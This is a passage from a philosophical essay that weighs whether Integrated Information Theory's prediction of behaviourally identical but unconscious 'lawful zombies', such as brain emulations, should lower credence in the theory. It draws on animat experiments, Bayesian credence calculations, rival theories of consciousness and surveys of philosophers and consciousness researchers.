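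The individual brains support this account less well than the correlation does. The most successful animat reached 88 per cent of the maximum score, and its steering relied mainly on a feed-forward circuit, helped by a memory element that fed back into itself. Another animat, which used a feedback loop between its memory and its movements, reached 74 per cent. In most animats, the most integrated part of the brain consisted only of sensors and movement elements. Edlund and colleagues also say that highly integrated networks are not easy to evolve.

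Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested whether harder tasks favour integration. Their animats had two sensors, four internal elements and two movement elements, and played a game like *Tetris*. Blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and the animat had to catch some sizes and avoid others. The sensors were one unit apart, so only a block at least three units wide could activate both at once. Each population had 100 animats, which started with no connections and evolved for 60,000 generations. The researchers ran each task 50 times and traced one line of descent per run.

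| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Lines with a perfect final score | Perfect lines with Φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0 | – |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0 | – |

In task 1 an animat could tell a large block from a small one at a glance, but it needed some memory to tell which way the block was moving. More than half of the animats that played perfectly had no integration according to the 2014 version of IIT. In one lineage, the brain became integrated, then lost that integration a few thousand generations later, and its score jumped.

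In task 2 the animats needed memory to judge size as well as direction, and 16 of the 22 perfect players had integrated brains. Task 4 required them to combine information from at least three moments. All eight lines that scored above 90 per cent had integrated brains. The best brain without integration scored 89.8 per cent, and the best overall scored 97.7 per cent.

Albantakis and colleagues then made task 1 harder by disabling one sensor, which forced the animats to rely on memory. Average integration rose to roughly the level of task 4. Since the falling blocks hadn't changed, this is good evidence that the need for memory, rather than something peculiar to task 4, favours integration. A later study, *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, found significantly lower Φ when the animats' success didn't depend on how they interacted.

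Integrated brains may also have the advantage of variety. Among the perfect players of task 1, those with integrated brains showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, compared with 44 among those without. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that a more varied population is more likely to include animals that can already cope when conditions change. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, examined this by making the task harder for animats that had already mastered it.

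These results all depend on limits the researchers chose. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a brain with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time. Real animals do face limits, since a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. But nobody knows whether results from four internal elements extend to billions of neurons, which leave more room for separate modules. The cerebellum, which according to IIT contributes almost nothing to experience, shows that evolution can produce an enormous structure made largely of modules.

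### Does efficiency explain experience?

Even if larger simulations confirmed these findings, the findings would directly explain only why animals have feedback in their brains. A functionalist could accept every result and say that animals are conscious because of what their brains compute, and that feedback is the most efficient way to compute it. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020), which proposes a rival condition for consciousness, objects that IIT's supporters can justify appealing to efficiency only by adding it to their axioms and postulates.

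Hanson and Walker grant that feedback and Φ generally go with efficiency, although their small circuits are exceptions. If natural selection favours efficient brains, it favours integration only where integration makes them more efficient.

IIT's supporters can reply that they never meant efficiency to explain experience by itself. If an experience *is* a certain causal structure, then whatever explains why animals have the structure also explains why they have the experience, just as an explanation of why our bodies contain so much H₂O also explains why they contain so much water. The reply is correct if the identity holds, and IIT's supporters have to defend the identity in any case. Chalmers relies on unexplained laws where IIT's supporters rely on an identity, so Flanagan and Polger's puzzle adds little to what either side already has to explain.

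An older argument, made by William James in 1890, is harder for both to answer. Harmful things mostly feel bad and beneficial things mostly feel good. If feelings had no effects, being burned might just as well have felt delightful, and we would still have pulled our hands away. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the laws connecting brains with experience happen to produce this match.

IIT's supporters can say that pain does have effects, because it is part of what moves the hand. But they also believe a machine could pull its hand away without any pain. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it would have favoured any structure that moved the hand in time without using too many resources, however that structure felt. To explain the match between how pain feels and what it does, IIT's supporters need to show that structures which make animals withdraw tend to feel bad. Their best-developed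 account of this kind concerns why visual space feels extended, which doesn't help with pain. Functionalists have a much easier answer, since many of them hold that pain is the state that makes an animal withdraw and avoid the cause in future.

### Judging other people and other animals

We ordinarily judge whether others are in pain by what they say and do. If IIT is true, this method can fail completely, since an unconscious duplicate would wince and complain like anyone else. That looks like a serious drawback, because nearly everything we believe about other minds depends on behaviour.

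Behaviour can mislead us about consciousness even without duplicates, as it does with sleepwalkers and dreamers. Tononi and Koch conclude that we can make a good first guess from behaviour about creatures that evolved by natural selection, but that with machines we have to examine the circuits.

If an observer had guessed that an animat's brain was integrated because it played task 1 perfectly, the guess would have been wrong slightly more often than right. In task 2, the same guess would have been right 16 times out of 22, and for the best players of task 4 it would have been right every time. So if IIT is true, behaviour becomes better evidence of experience as tasks demand more of a small brain. An engineer can always add more parts to a machine, so its behaviour is much weaker evidence of whether it is integrated.

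IIT's supporters can use brain structure as well as behaviour to judge whether other people are conscious. They can reason that other people have brains built like ours, with the same kinds of feedback, and so probably have similar experiences. The reasoning also extends to animals that can't speak. Tononi and Koch note that a bee has about 800,000 neurons, arranged in feedback circuits up to ten times as dense as those of the human neocortex. They don't claim to know whether a bee's brain works more like our cortex or our cerebellum, but IIT's supporters at least know what to look for.

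Before anyone knew about neurons, people could rely on behaviour to tell who was conscious because everything that could hold a conversation had a human brain. Their method was reliable even if IIT is true, just as colour and weight were a reliable guide to gold for anyone who had never come across a good imitation. It would become unreliable only once duplicates existed. Someone who received a message from a stranger could then no longer assume that a conscious being had written it, though she could still find out by inspecting the sender if she already accepted IIT.

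We could never identify a classic zombie by inspecting it, because its brain is physically identical to a conscious person's. No discovery could therefore reassure someone who thought classic zombies lived among us. Those who accept the conceivability argument avoid this worry by assuming that our laws always attach experience to brains like ours. IIT's supporters make a similar assumption when they trust the theory's identity between experience and cause-effect structure, so neither commitment makes it harder to know whether other *people* are conscious.

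### Other theories and their zombies

Supporters of many other theories also deny experience to some things that would behave as we do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen objections to conscious digital computers into three levels, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr. An objection may concern the outputs a system gives for its inputs, the algorithm that produces them, or the physical parts that run the algorithm. Functionalists disagree about the first two levels. Some hold that giving the right outputs is enough, a view Campero and colleagues trace to Alan Turing, while Chalmers and others hold that the right algorithm or inner organisation is also necessary. IIT's objection is at the physical level, as are six others, including some that appeal to electromagnetic fields or to the complexity of living tissue.

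Chandaria and colleagues use a similar scheme with five levels and place each theory at the level it treats as critical. Behaviour is the coarsest level. If a theory makes experience depend on anything finer, two systems could behave alike and still differ in experience. If the laws of nature allowed both to exist, they would be a person and a lawful zombie. Only someone who thinks the right behaviour is always enough for experience can rule this out in advance, and most functionalists don't want to say that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists who ignore inner workings face the usual objections to behaviourism.

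The table shows what several views imply about whether each duplicate has experience. Defenders of these views have rarely discussed all three machines, so some entries are inferences from what a view requires.

| View | Look-up table | Unfolded brain | Emulation on a conventional computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism based on inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functionalism based on inner organisation | No | Disputed, because different parts do the work at each step | Yes |
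| Global workspace theory | No, unless the workspace is defined by its outward effects | Depends on whether information can be broadcast without feedback | Yes, if broadcasting within a program counts |
| Recurrent processing theory | No | No | Depends on whether feedback within a program counts |
| IIT | Almost none | Almost none | Probably almost none |
| Biological views | No | No, unless the parts are living cells | No |

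Many functionalists therefore agree with IIT's supporters about the look-up table. This commits them to little, because a table that could hold an hour's conversation almost certainly can't exist in our world. If so, a mindless table is a zombie possible only under other laws, and it doesn't affect the link between behaviour and experience in our world.

They face a harder decision about the unfolded brain, which the laws of nature do allow. If they count it as conscious, they have to explain why it doesn't matter that a new set of parts takes over at every step. If they don't, they too accept lawful zombies. Supporters of recurrent processing theory have to say it isn't conscious, since no signal in it ever returns to an earlier area. So IIT is unusual but not alone in implying that this machine isn't conscious, and anyone who rejects IIT for that reason alone would also have to reject recurrent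 processing theory.

IIT's supporters disagree most sharply with functionalists about the emulation. Defenders of biological views also deny that an emulation would be conscious, because they think experience requires living tissue. Suppose engineers run the same emulated brain on a conventional computer and on a neuromorphic device with one physical unit for each neuron. Functionalists who think consciousness depends on inner organisation would call both machines conscious, and defenders of biological views would call neither conscious. IIT's supporters would expect experience only in the neuromorphic device, although both machines are made of silicon and give the same answers.

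This verdict is IIT's heaviest commitment, because the emulation keeps far more of the person than a look-up table does, and people might build it. It also exposes the theory to the argument from gradual replacement, which doesn't apply to the other two machines. The unfolded brain is the lightest commitment of the three, since it differs from us in a way anyone can check and no one is likely to build it. It is also a lighter commitment than the classic zombie, because a physicalist can accept it and its talk about experience has an ordinary explanation.

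The conclusion about emulations could still change, because nobody has done the calculation for a real computer. If someone found a large complex in the hardware, IIT would imply that the computer was conscious, but its experience would depend on its circuits, not on the simulated neurons. It might therefore report a headache while having an experience no human has had.

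## How much credence should a theory lose for predicting lawful zombies?

If IIT is true, someone could probably build an emulation that complains of a headache but feels almost nothing. Many people find this so hard to believe that they reject the theory. Whether they should depends on how strongly they believed it before and how much they can trust their sense of what is incredible. Philosophers express degrees of belief as *credences*, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Consistent credences obey the laws of probability, so we can calculate how confident one belief should make us in another.

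### A limit on belief in IIT

If one claim entails another, nobody can consistently be more confident of the first than of the second. If it is raining in Paris, it is raining in France, so the chance of rain in Paris can't be higher than the chance of rain somewhere in France. Let Z be the claim that the laws of nature allow a lawful zombie. If IIT entails Z, then

P(IIT) ≤ P(Z)

Someone whose credence in lawful zombies is 0.1 therefore can't have a credence of 0.3 in IIT.

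The limit is stricter than IIT alone would make it, because recurrent processing theory and most biological views also entail Z. At most one of these theories can be fully correct about which systems have experience, so credences in them add up. Someone who gives IIT a credence of 0.15 and the others 0.30 in total must give lawful zombies at least 0.45.

The limit does not tell us which credence to change. Suppose a student gives IIT 0.30 and lawful zombies 0.10, and thinks the two have nothing to do with each other. Her credences in the four combinations are then:

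| | Lawful zombies possible | Lawful zombies impossible |
|---|---|---|
| IIT true | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| IIT false | 0.07 | 0.63 |

When she learns of the entailment, she has to give up the combination she gave 0.27. The others add up to 0.73, so she divides each by 0.73 to make them add up to 1 again. Her credence in IIT falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04, and her credence in lawful zombies rises to about 0.14. She has lost most of her credence in IIT because of a logical discovery, without learning anything new about brains.

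But she could also reply that she gave lawful zombies a credence of 0.10 without thinking about it, and that her reasons for believing IIT are reasons to raise that credence. Whether she should lower her credence in IIT or raise her credence in lawful zombies depends on what supported the 0.10.

For the unfolded brain, the entailment needs only the assumption that engineers can make the backward influence between parts very small. For an emulation on a conventional computer, it also needs the assumption that the hardware contains no large complex, which nobody has shown for a real machine. Call this assumption H, and let Z_E be the claim that such an emulation would have almost no experience. The limit is then

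P(IIT) × P(H | IIT) ≤ P(Z_E)

where P(H | IIT) is the probability of H if IIT is true. Suppose someone gives Z_E only 0.1. If she is certain of H, her credence in IIT can be at most 0.1, but if she gives H an even chance, it can be as high as 0.2.

Doubts about the hardware therefore allow more credence in IIT, but they don't answer every objection. Even if H is false, IIT implies that the computer's experience would depend on its circuits and not on the simulated neurons. Someone who is sure that an emulation of a woman would feel her headache has to reject IIT whatever the hardware is like.

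The limit applies only to what Barrett and colleagues call the strong version of IIT. Someone who accepts only the weak version, as a guide to the correlates of consciousness in people, doesn't have to believe in lawful zombies.

### Would we have the intuition anyway?

Most people who give lawful zombies a low credence rely on an intuition that anything which talks, jokes and complains exactly as a person does must have experience. We can treat the fact that people have this intuition as evidence. Its strength depends on how probable it is that people would have the intuition if IIT is true, compared with how probable it is if IIT is false. The first probability divided by the second is the *Bayes factor*. It changes the *odds* on the theory, which are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false:

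odds after = Bayes factor × odds before

A credence of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The table shows what different Bayes factors would do to it.

| Bayes factor | Odds on IIT afterwards | Credence in IIT afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 1/10 | 0.025 | 0.02 |

If the factor is 1, the intuition isn't evidence either way, and if it is 1/10, the intuition cuts the theory's odds to a tenth of what they were. For the factor to be 1/10, people would have to be ten times as likely to have the intuition if IIT is false as if it is true. Since no probability is higher than 1, they could have at most a one in ten chance of having it if IIT is true.

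That is hard to believe, because people readily see a mind in anything that behaves as if it had one. Chandaria and colleagues cite Dennett's view that we evolved to treat whatever acts sensibly as having beliefs and desires, because this helps us predict its behavior. They add that our ancestors may have done better by seeing too many minds than too few, since overlooking an agent could be more dangerous than imagining one. For example, mistaking a bear for a rock may be fatal, while the opposite mistake only wastes a little time.

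Natural selection would have given us this habit whether IIT or functionalism is true. Our ancestors never met an unfolded brain or an emulation, so nothing could have taught them to make an exception. We should therefore expect people to find mindless duplicates unbelievable even if such duplicates are possible.

A more general argument suggests that the factor should be exactly 1. IIT and functionalism are theories about which physical systems have experience. They don't disagree about how neurons fire, so they make the same predictions about what people say when told about a duplicate. Suppose a critic of IIT had a simulated twin like the one Shanahan imagines for Tononi in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. Matching chains of cause and effect would lead both of them to call a mindless duplicate incredible, even if Tononi and Koch are right about emulations and the twin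 is itself a mindless duplicate.

This argument would also rule out a mathematician's hunch that a theorem is true as evidence, since the hunch comes from neurons and the theorem did not make them fire. Her hunch is still evidence, because her earlier hunches have usually turned out to be right. Intuitions about consciousness could be evidence in the same way if people's earlier intuitions had usually been right. People do have a good record about other people, and perhaps about dogs, but nobody has one about machines, because nobody has ever been able to check whether a machine has experience.

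The intuition also depends on how the duplicate is described. In John Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules. To people outside, the answers seem to come from a native speaker. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 67 per cent of respondents said that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18 per cent said that it does. Understanding is not the same as experience, but the result suggests that perfect answers stop impressing people once they have seen the process behind them. An unfolded brain would seem like a person to someone talking to it by telephone, but like thousands of tonnes of machinery to someone in its warehouse.

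Wording also affects intuitions, since people in the experiments of *Zombie Intuitions* responded differently to a "zombie" than to a "duplicate". An intuition that depends on the label or the point of view is weak evidence about the machine.

A Bayes factor of about 1/2 is the strongest that the intuition against lawful zombies can justify. Even if people were certain to have this intuition in a world without lawful zombies, they would surely be at least as likely as not to have it in a world with them. The true factor is probably closer to 1.

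We probably couldn't get better evidence by living with such machines either. Shanahan thinks we should wait until we meet human-level artificial intelligence, then work through our doubts by observing and interacting with it. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul". We might well come to have that attitude towards an emulated friend, but we would do so whether or not she felt anything. Our attitude would therefore be evidence of how people respond to emulations, not of whether IIT is true.

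### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who starts with a credence of 0.20 in IIT may have chosen that figure because she already finds the theory's zombies hard to believe. If so, lowering it again for the same reason would count that reason twice. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) illustrate this kind of mistake with Wittgenstein's story of a man who doubts a report in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. Their model combines evidence about whether AI systems and animals are conscious, and they warn that counting related pieces of evidence separately can exaggerate their strength.

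She can check by asking what credence she would have in IIT if it had no implications for duplicates. Suppose her answer is 1/3, which is odds of 1/2. A Bayes factor of 1/2 lowers the odds to 1/4, or a credence of 0.20. In that case her figure already includes the intuition, and counting it again would wrongly lower her credence to 0.11.

If a thousand people share the intuition because they all judge minds by behaviour, their agreement is no more evidence than one person's intuition. The argument from gradual replacement also overlaps with the intuition, because part of its appeal is that we trust what rational, attentive beings tell us about their experience. Someone who has already lowered her credence in a theory because of the replacement argument should give the bare intuition less weight.

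Judging how evidence should move a credence is easier than judging where the credence should start. Shiller and colleagues make this point about their own results, advising readers to trust the direction and size of the changes in probability more than the final values. They began with a probability of 1/6 that each system is conscious, partly because that choice made differences between systems easy to see.

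### IIT among its rivals

If we use a single Bayes factor for IIT, we assume that every alternative to IIT rules out lawful zombies, but many don't. Suppose that, before considering the intuition, someone gives a credence of 0.40 to functionalism, the only one of her listed views that rules out lawful zombies, and 0.15 to IIT. She gives a total of 0.30 to other theories that allow lawful zombies, such as recurrent processing theory and biological views. The remaining 0.15 goes to the possibility that none of these views is right, in which case she has no idea whether the true theory allows lawful zombies.

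Suppose also that people would have the intuition with probability 0.9 if there can be no lawful zombies, and 0.45 if there can, which is the factor of 1/2 again. For the undecided part of her credence, she uses the midpoint, 0.675. She multiplies each credence by the matching probability, then divides each product by their sum, 0.66375.

| View | Before | Probability of the intuition | Product | After |
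|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| IIT | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.0675 | 0.10 |
| Other theories that allow lawful zombies | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.20 |
| Undecided | 0.15 | 0.675 | 0.10125 | 0.15 |

IIT loses about a third of its credence, compared with nearly half when the Bayes factor was 1/2 against all alternatives. Many of the alternatives also allow lawful zombies, so the average probability of the intuition across them is about 0.70. The Bayes factor against IIT as a whole is therefore 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64.

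IIT is still half as credible as the other theories that allow lawful zombies, because they all made the intuition equally probable. Lawful zombies are therefore no reason to prefer recurrent processing theory or a biological view to IIT. With a much stronger factor of 1/10, IIT would fall to about 0.03 and the others to about 0.06, which is the same ratio.

The 0.15 for unknown theories is the least certain figure in the calculation. Shiller and colleagues left such a category out of their model because they did not know what probability to give it or what it would predict. Here, what the unknown theories predict makes little difference, since IIT would end at 0.11 if all of them allowed lawful zombies and at just under 0.10 if none did.

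How much credence IIT loses also depends on the duplicate. All the functionalists in the example agree that an emulation would be conscious, but they may disagree about the unfolded brain. Suppose half of functionalism's 0.40 belongs to versions on which using new parts at every step removes the experience. Those versions allow lawful zombies too, and IIT then falls only from 0.15 to 0.12. So the intuition counts most against IIT in the case of the emulation, where it is least certain what IIT implies.

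On the same figures, the intuition raises the person's credence that the duplicate is conscious from 0.475 (0.40 plus half of the undecided 0.15) to about 0.64. The person still thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an emulation would feel nothing. Chandaria and colleagues combine credences in theories in a similar way to assess current language models. In their illustrative calculations, the probability that such a model is conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how people read the evidence and which theories they favour.

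### The odd consequences of other theories

If odd consequences count against IIT, they should count against its rivals too. The best-known one for functionalism comes from Block's 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism*. He imagined persuading the government of China to run a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens would have a two-way radio and carry out one instruction of a program, and satellites would show everyone a letter for the system's current state. The nation would control an artificial body by radio. Later writers usually give each citizen the job of one neuron instead.

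If the program has the right organisation, functionalists have to say that when someone pinches the artificial body, there is a pain that no citizen feels. Block thought this absurd, or at least very doubtful. He recognised that it also seems strange for a lump of grey tissue to feel anything. But we know from our own case that brains do, so we have an overwhelming reason to ignore that intuition, and we have no such reason to ignore the one about the nation.

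Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, had tried to avoid such cases by stipulating that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can themselves feel pain. Block answered with another story, in which tiny beings from a distant part of the universe build spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. We visit their region and eat food made of these ships, and eventually our bodies consist of them. We notice no change, and it seems wrong to say that we have lost all experience because the ships have pilots.

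The story is awkward for IIT as well. The theory's rule that complexes can't overlap allows Tononi and Koch to deny that the United States has a mind. But it also implies that if each tiny pilot had a higher φs than the whole brain, the person would lose consciousness on this diet while chatting as before.

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks every theory of the mind has this problem, a claim he calls *universal bizarreness*. He argues that any theory worked out in detail will conflict sharply with common sense at some point, because common sense about the mind is inconsistent and no consistent theory could agree with all of it. His example for physicalists is the United States. Its citizens exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country responds to threats and keeps records of its past. He argues that physicalists who would count strange enough aliens as conscious should probably count the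 United States too.

If Schwitzgebel is right, we should expect a bizarre consequence from the true theory as much as from a false one, so merely finding one in IIT is no evidence for or against it. But he hasn't shown that all theories are equally bizarre, and someone who trusts her intuitions at all can still compare theories case by case.

Suppose she treats the nation as evidence against functionalism the same way she treated the duplicate as evidence against IIT. She then gives a probability of 0.9 to people finding a conscious nation incredible if the nation has no experience, 0.45 if it does, and 0.675 if she can't say whether it does. For simplicity, suppose also that IIT and the other theories imply that the nation isn't conscious. For IIT, this requires the nation's φs to be lower than that of a single citizen's brain.

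She can then add the flat grid of XOR gates that Tononi accepted as conscious. Functionalists and supporters of most other theories would say it isn't conscious. The table uses the same three probabilities for each intuition, and some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| View | At the start | After the duplicate | After the nation as well | After the grid as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
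| Functionalism | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| IIT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Other theories that allow lawful zombies | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Undecided | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Functionalists have to accept that the nation is conscious, and everyone else has to accept that the duplicate isn't. Both consequences are incredible, so they almost cancel out. IIT should lose more credence for predicting that the grid is conscious than for predicting zombies. Its rivals don't share that odd prediction, so it also lowers IIT's standing against the other theories that allow lawful zombies.

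These figures assume that each intuition halves the odds, which is probably too much weight in every case. A nation has no face and acts too slowly for us to respond to it as we do to a person, so we would find its pain incredible even if it were real. A grid of logic gates does nothing that would make us see a mind in it. Supporters of IIT who dismiss the intuition about duplicates because we judge minds by behaviour must let functionalists dismiss the intuition about the nation for the same reason. Functionalists who use the duplicate against IIT also can't ignore the nation.

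### Why classic zombies leave these credences alone

Someone who becomes convinced that classic zombies are possible has to reconsider whether physicalism is true. Chandaria and colleagues separate that question, about what consciousness is, from the *mapping problem* of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. They argue that people can work on the mapping problem without settling what consciousness is.

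Suppose someone gives physicalism 0.6 and dualism 0.4. Whichever of them is true, she thinks there is a probability of 0.15 that IIT is right about which systems in our world have experience. The conceivability argument then persuades her, and her credence in dualism rises to 0.8. Her credence in IIT's mapping is now

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.15

which is what it was before. The calculation gives the same result for functionalism, or for any other theory that she thinks equally probable on both views of what consciousness is.

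She does have to change how she states these theories. As an identity claim, IIT rules out classic zombies, so she cannot accept it in that form. But she can believe that in our world a psychophysical law attaches experience to the structures IIT describes. A functionalist who accepts classic zombies can likewise fall back on Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance. The two would still disagree about whether an emulation has experience.

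The separation fails if someone thinks a mapping fits one view of consciousness better than the other. Suppose she gives IIT's mapping a credence of 0.10 if physicalism is true and 0.25 if dualism is true. Raising her credence in dualism from 0.4 to 0.8 then raises her credence in the mapping from 0.16 to 0.22. But it isn't clear which of the two views a given mapping should fit better. Many physicalists are functionalists, who would expect a silicon copy of a brain to be conscious, but Chalmers, a prominent dualist, also thinks a silicon copy of his brain would be conscious.

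Chandaria and colleagues leave out only views on which no one could ever discover the mapping. If God gave souls to some bodies and not others without any rule, then both classic and lawful zombies would be possible, and neither IIT nor functionalism would be true.

People's opinions about classic zombies are only loosely related to their views on physicalism. For one PhilPapers survey, *Highest linear correlations* reports a correlation of 0.248 (out of a maximum of 1) between accepting that zombies are metaphysically possible and rejecting physicalism. Many people reject physicalism for other reasons, such as religious ones.

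### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take its 2020 survey, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists three possible answers to the question about zombies: inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, and metaphysically possible. The table shows the most relevant results, as percentages of those who answered each question. The remaining respondents gave other answers.

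| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16, conceivable but not possible 37, possible 24 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33, dualism 22, identity theory 13, panpsychism 8, eliminativism 5 |
| A digital emulation replaces someone's brain | She dies 54, she survives 28 |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3, no 82 |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39, no 27 |

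The PhilPapers survey doesn't show how many philosophers think the laws of nature allow zombies, because it had no question about that. A supporter of IIT who takes its identity claim seriously would choose "conceivable but not metaphysically possible", and so would many functionalists, although the two groups disagree completely about whether emulations are conscious. The 24 per cent who think zombies are metaphysically possible include people like Chalmers, who expect no zombies in our world.

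The other answers suggest that belief in lawful zombies is not unusual. Functionalism is the most popular theory of consciousness, but two-thirds of respondents did not choose it. Identity theorists who think that pain is a state of living nerve cells have to allow that a silicon duplicate could feel none. Twice as many philosophers chose death as survival when asked about emulation. Someone who chose death need not think that the emulation would be a zombie, since a different conscious being could take the dead person's place. When PhilPapers asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent survival. More may have chosen death for emulation partly because they doubted that the computer would have any experience.

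These percentages measure how many philosophers chose each theory, not how much credence they gave it. If every philosopher gave functionalism a credence of 0.4 and three other theories 0.2 each, all of them would choose functionalism, and it would score 100 per cent. So the survey doesn't establish 0.40 or 0.33 as the right starting credence.

### What consciousness researchers believe

Scientists' opinions of IIT vary with how well they know the field. Michel, Fleming and colleagues (2018), in *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, questioned 249 people, about 40 per cent of whom were experts on consciousness. Respondents as a whole most often chose global workspace theory as the most promising (about 28 per cent), while non-experts most often chose IIT (about 22 per cent). "Most promising" is also a weaker judgement than "most probably true", since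 a theory can inspire good experiments and still be false.

In 2022 Jolien Francken and colleagues reported a survey of 166 researchers who had attended meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Most thought that machines could be conscious. This result doesn't count against IIT's supporters, who could agree because they allow that a neuromorphic machine would be conscious.

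Shiller and colleagues asked thirteen experts about IIT more directly. The experts rated the plausibility, from 0 to 10, of the thirteen *stances* in the group's model, which are theories of consciousness or looser views about what counts as evidence for it. Ten experts rated IIT, and their average was 1.90, the second lowest. Only the view that consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields scored lower, at 1.69. Four of the ten gave IIT zero, and one gave it 8. Without the 8, the average would have been 1.2. The highest average, 5.92, went to the view that a system is more likely to be conscious the more its information processing resembles ours.

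Shiller and colleagues turn the ratings into weights by dividing each average by the total, which gives IIT about 3.4 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent under equal weights. If someone adopted 0.034 as her credence in IIT, counting the intuition about duplicates against the theory would change that credence little, since even a Bayes factor of 1/2 would only lower it to 0.017.

A weight based on thirteen experts' plausibility ratings is a rough guide at best, and those ratings are not probabilities. One expert gave one stance a 10 and another a 9, which would be impossible if the ratings were credences in competing theories.

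The ratings also suggest that experts doubt IIT for reasons other than its allowing lawful zombies. If that were their objection, they should have been equally hard on the biological stance, which treats any difference from living systems as a reason to doubt that something is conscious. Most of its supporters would say that an emulation feels nothing, yet its average was 5.53, the third highest. Experts may instead object to IIT because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, or because the theory finds consciousness in very simple systems.

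The model's version of IIT is much less strict than the theory itself. Shiller and colleagues describe each stance by the features that count as evidence of consciousness, which for IIT include combining information from many sources, coherence, and feedback. They define feedback as signals looping back to earlier stages of processing, but don't say whether the loops have to be in the hardware. An emulated brain has feedback and integration in its program, so it could score well on the model's IIT stance, although Tononi and Koch deny that it would have the person's experience.

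The difference is largest for the unfolded brain, to which IIT gives a φs of zero. On the IIT stance, the model treats feedback as only "moderate support" for consciousness. It translates that label into a 0.75 probability that a conscious system has feedback and a 0.5 probability that an unconscious one does. Finding no feedback therefore only halves the odds that a system is conscious (0.25/0.5). On the model's main version of recurrent processing theory, the same finding divides them by about ten.

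The experts saw a description of each stance before they rated it. Those who relied on the description were judging a version of IIT that hardly commits anyone to lawful zombies, while those who already knew the theory may have judged the original version. Either way, their low ratings are poor evidence that lawful zombies make a theory implausible.
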